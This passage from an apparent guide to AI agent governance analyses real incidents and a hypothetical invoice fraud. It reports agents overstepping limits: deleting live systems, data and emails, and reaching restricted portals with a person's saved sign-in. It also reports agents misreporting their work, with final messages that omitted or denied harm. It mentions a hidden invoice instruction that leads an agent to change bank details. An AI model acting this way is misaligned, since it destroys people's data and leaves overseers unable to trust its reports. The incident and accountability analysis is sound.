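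The accounts of the December event conflict less than the headlines suggest, since the agent decided to delete the system and its permissions allowed it to. Amazon is right that a firm should fix the permissions first, because it can control them more reliably than an agent's decisions.

"User error" still leaves unclear who was accountable. If the role was too broad, the person who configured or approved it made the mistake. If the engineer should have watched the agent more closely, the mistake was the engineer's, or that of a manager who allowed unattended use. In its statement, Amazon didn't specify which. The company later made peer review mandatory for production access, a remedy that fits a missing check better than one careless user.

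### PocketOS and its suppliers

On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted data belonging to PocketOS, a Utah company that provides software to car-rental firms. The Substack writer mhsu2112 describes a chain of four companies. PocketOS was using the agent, which ran inside the coding program Cursor on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. The agent sent a single request to the hosting company Railway, whose system deleted the data.

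The agent confessed in this incident too. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, quotes it as citing a rule against destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, and saying that it had "violated every principle I was given". The agent had deleted the data through the hosting company's interface, so the quoted rule did not literally cover what it did, and obeying that rule might not have prevented the deletion.

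Each of the four companies could have reduced the risk. PocketOS could have kept the agent from accessing a credential that could delete live data, and Railway could have required a person to confirm the deletion. Cursor and Anthropic could have made the agent more cautious. But PocketOS's customers had a contract with PocketOS, so it had to answer to them whatever its suppliers had done.

mhsu2112 wants accident reports like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, the independent US agency that investigates plane crashes, and drafted a prototype for PocketOS. It draws on posts from the company's chief executive and from Railway, with two AI models helping to write it. An independent agency could have demanded logs and questioned the staff. One of the models also came from Anthropic, whose older model was involved in the incident.

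This table compares the three cases:

| | Replit | AWS Cost Explorer | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority the agent held | It could change live data | An engineer's broad permissions | It could delete stored data |
| Where the authority came from | The platform's design | A misconfigured role | A working credential for the host |
| Who was in charge of the agent | Lemkin gave it tasks, Replit controlled the platform | AWS engineers, with no owner named publicly | PocketOS, with tools from Cursor and Anthropic |
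| Check that could have stopped it | Separate databases | A second engineer's approval | A narrower credential or a confirmation |
| Who raised the alarm publicly | Lemkin | Unnamed employees, through the press | PocketOS |
| Who explained it publicly | Replit's chief executive | Amazon's spokesperson and website | PocketOS's chief executive and Railway |

None of the three involves finance. Payments and trading make up ten of the 199 agent incidents that Wang and colleagues studied. The largest loss they describe occurred when an agent got the unit of a token amount wrong and transferred about $441,000 in cryptocurrency. The size of the loss is uncertain, since the headlines they cite give both $250,000 and $442,000. None of the five current models they tested repeated the mistake, but an older, smaller one did. A fixed cap on transfers would have limited the loss whichever model the agent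 used.

### A deletion wrongly blamed on an agent

In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* a month before its premiere. Its sources said the production company had given the agent access to the server (Örn, 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*). The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown" but said it knew nothing about AI being involved.

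*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4 investigated and found that a person had deleted the show by mistake, that a backup had failed and that no AI was involved. The raw footage survived, but the crew had to edit the season again, which pushed the premiere into 2027.

The broadcaster's finding comes from its own investigation, so it isn't independent. But the false story was easy to believe after the Replit and PocketOS incidents, and a firm could come to rely on such stories. If a clerk at the manufacturer deletes a supplier file and blames the agent, the firm doesn't have to discipline anyone. Separate accounts for agents and people protect against this, because the log would record whose login deleted the file, as long as the agent never uses the clerk's.

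### Gaps that appear in more than one case

Agents often work with permissions already given to a person, so they don't need to acquire their own. The Amazon engineer's role is one example. In another, coding agents pushed internal screenshots to public websites under employees' accounts. In September 2026, the Australian government began an investigation after an OpenAI agent accessed government health portals. When Wang and colleagues recreated that incident, agents used a person's saved sign-in to enter a restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions.

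Elsayed and Jones report that agents in large firms usually run with their creators' access. One interviewee, who works in healthcare, worried that a colleague without access to patient records could get to them through an agent built by someone with access.

Several firms and users also relied on an instruction where they needed a control, as Lemkin did with his code freeze. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, told her personal agent to suggest deletions and wait for her approval. Her inbox was so large that the agent lost this instruction while condensing its working notes, and it deleted more than 200 emails. ICAEW reports that she had tested the agent on a small dummy inbox and called the episode a "rookie mistake" on her part, but the software was also at fault for losing her instruction.

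After an incident like this, a manager may first repeat the rule in stronger terms, but Wang and colleagues found that restating a rule left most of the harm in place. A warning that named the hazard and its consequence, for example that the tests would erase the production database, reduced harm for all five models. But a firm that knows enough to write that warning can often remove the hazard instead.

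The public accounts of the Replit and PocketOS incidents also show that control is divided among companies when vendors are involved. It's unclear from these accounts whether any of those companies had a named owner for the agent, because a company can have one and still let its chief executive or press office speak publicly.

Approval without understanding, which was very common in Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands, doesn't explain these cases either. In the Amazon case, the reported problem was that nobody reviewed the action. When Wang and colleagues added a confirmation step to their rebuilt incidents, none of the five models caused harm. However, the "user" was a program that approved only what the task required and never got tired or fell behind, so the result is weak evidence about a supervisor with 300 lines to approve. One model also finished a smaller share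 of tasks with confirmation (7 of 27) than without any added safeguard (94 of 234).

### What incident counts can and can't measure

According to a widely quoted statistic, AI incidents rose 55 percent, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. *Who's in control of your business?* (Vincze, 2026) takes these figures from Stanford's AI Index, which uses the AI Incident Database. The figures cover all kinds of AI, so they don't show how often agents fail. Vincze runs a company that sells AI governance services.

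Wang and colleagues count only incidents involving AI agents. They found 199, with 63 from 2025 and 136 from the first ten months of 2026. Most of the growth came from incidents without an attacker, which rose from 13 to 77. Of the 72 incidents that caused harm outside tests and demonstrations, 62 had no attacker. The most common causes were acting on the wrong target (23 incidents) and taking a high-impact action without a check such as a confirmation or limit (21). Only seven came from an agent breaking an explicit rule, though some of the best-known stories are of that kind.

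These numbers can't provide a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agents were running or how many tasks they completed. If ten times as many firms used agents in 2026, a doubling of incidents would mean fewer incidents per firm. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about its own catalog of 487 records. It also notes that the counts depend on who publishes. Among records in which a generative AI agent acted, 24 percent involved actual harm, but the share rises to 40 percent without the ten largest sources. Firms also rarely announce that a control worked. The researchers disclose a conflict of interest, since their employer sells security products for agents.

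Incident totals also depend on who or what classifies the incidents. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, counts the Kiro case as an AI incident and mentions at least two outages. Amazon disputes both points. Wang and colleagues had to correct 76 of the 253 reports they first collected, usually by changing a number, a date or a model's name. They also found that two reports, including the Swedish television story, conflicted with their sources.

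Public cases probably overrepresent dramatic deletions. A duplicate payment of $4,800 doesn't attract reporters, and the firm has little reason to publicize it.

### Stopping the agent and preserving the evidence

Consider the version of the manufacturer's invoice agent that gained new permissions in March, May and July. Suppose that in August it changes a supplier's bank details and pays $4,900 to a fraudster. The batch supervisor realizes what has happened when the real supplier calls to ask for its money.

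She disables the agent's account without waiting to find out whose fault it is. Treasury holds any payments the agent has already scheduled and calls the bank to try to recover the $4,900. The call can't wait for the investigation to end, because the chance of recovery falls quickly.

Next, Paul Stenning in IT copies the full record of the payment and the history of the agent's permissions before anyone edits the agent's instructions or restarts it. He also asks the vendor in writing to keep its logs. Wang and colleagues found that public reports seldom include the model version, the prompt or the system output just before the harmful step. Without these, even skilled people with plenty of time may be unable to establish the cause.

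The agent's own account of the payment cannot replace these records. In the rebuilt incidents, one model's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions, and another model's did so in 18 of 49.

The firm then withdraws the agent's credentials. Disabling its main account may leave other keys working, such as one for the bank or one that belongs to an employee, so Stenning should replace every credential the agent could read. He should keep the disabled account, since deleting it could make the old logs harder to interpret. If a fraudster might already have a key, Stenning replaces it before copying the remaining records.

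### Tracing the authority and testing the cause

The investigator now traces each permission the agent used to the person who granted it. The IT employee let the agent edit supplier records, the temporary supervisor let it approve small invoices, and the project manager raised the invoice limit to $5,000. The investigator asks whether each person had the authority to make the change and whether Hagen, the agent's owner, knew about it.

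The answer should be a person's name. "IT did it" or "the system allowed it" means that the investigator has to keep going.

She can test the cause the way Wang and colleagues did. They compare how often harm occurs with the suspected hazard and without it:

$$\text{effect of the hazard} = \Pr(\text{harm with it}) - \Pr(\text{harm without it})$$

The firm builds an offline copy of the process with no real accounts. It runs the agent 20 times on the fraudulent invoice and 20 times on a copy in which harmless text of the same length replaces the hidden instruction. If the agent changes the bank details in nine runs with the instruction and none without it, the estimated effect is 45 percentage points. These figures are invented.

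As with samples of invoices, a clean result doesn't rule out a problem, since the true rate of harm could still be about 20 percent after 15 harmless runs. The firm should also use the exact model version from August, because a newer one may no longer make the mistake.

Meanwhile, the manufacturer pays the real supplier, corrects the ledger and restores the bank details. It also checks every other supplier record the agent has edited since March, in case the supplier that called is not the only one affected. Its lawyers decide whether it must notify anyone else, and the controller considers whether the weakness affects the annual assessment of financial controls. Hagen agrees to restart the agent only after IT has removed the extra permissions and tested that they are gone.

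### Blame-free review and personal sanctions

In a blame-free review, people describe what they did and why, and the firm agrees not to punish them for an honest mistake. The main advantage is that the firm hears about problems earlier. The temporary supervisor may be the only person who knows why she let the agent approve small invoices. If she expects to lose her job, she has a strong reason to say she can't remember. She would also be less likely to report a near miss, such as a wrong payment she caught in time.

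Amazon reviews incidents, even those that don't affect customers, through a process it calls Correction of Error. This is good practice because a small failure can reveal the same weakness as a large one. But Amazon's public emphasis on "user error" could undermine the process, because an engineer who sees the company blame a user may hesitate to report the next mistake.

But if owners never face consequences for ignoring warnings, they are owners in name only. Suppose Hagen had received a report in July showing that the agent could edit bank details and approve payments, and had left it unread for a month. The firm would have given her the information and the power to act, and she would have used neither. It would be fair to reduce her bonus or remove her authority over agents, and other owners would probably then read their reports more carefully.

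If the firm separates the review from discipline, it can get most of the benefits of both. The review team finds out what happened and recommends changes. Other people decide on sanctions, and they don't punish anyone using what that person volunteered about an honest mistake. This protection shouldn't cover fraud, destroying records, hiding an incident or knowingly ignoring a serious warning. The firm has to announce these exceptions beforehand, and its lawyers should explain that a court might still be able to obtain the review.

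Whoever decides on sanctions should ask what the person knew, what power they had and whether they took reasonable steps, as British regulators do with senior managers in finance. The size of the loss is a poor guide, because a careless permission change that cost nothing may deserve a stronger response than a careful decision that cost $4,900.

In the August case, the IT employee followed a normal ticket and could not have known that the agent would later be able to approve payments. The temporary supervisor had no training on agents, and nobody had told her that she couldn't delegate her approvals. Neither should face a penalty. The project manager has more to explain, because he had no authority over payments and never lowered the limit after clearing the backlog. In this version of events, nobody told Hagen about any of the changes.

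The executive in charge of IT had approved a procedure that let staff expand an agent's permissions without its owner's signature. If internal audit had already warned him about that procedure, he should face the most serious consequences, even though he never worked with the agent directly.
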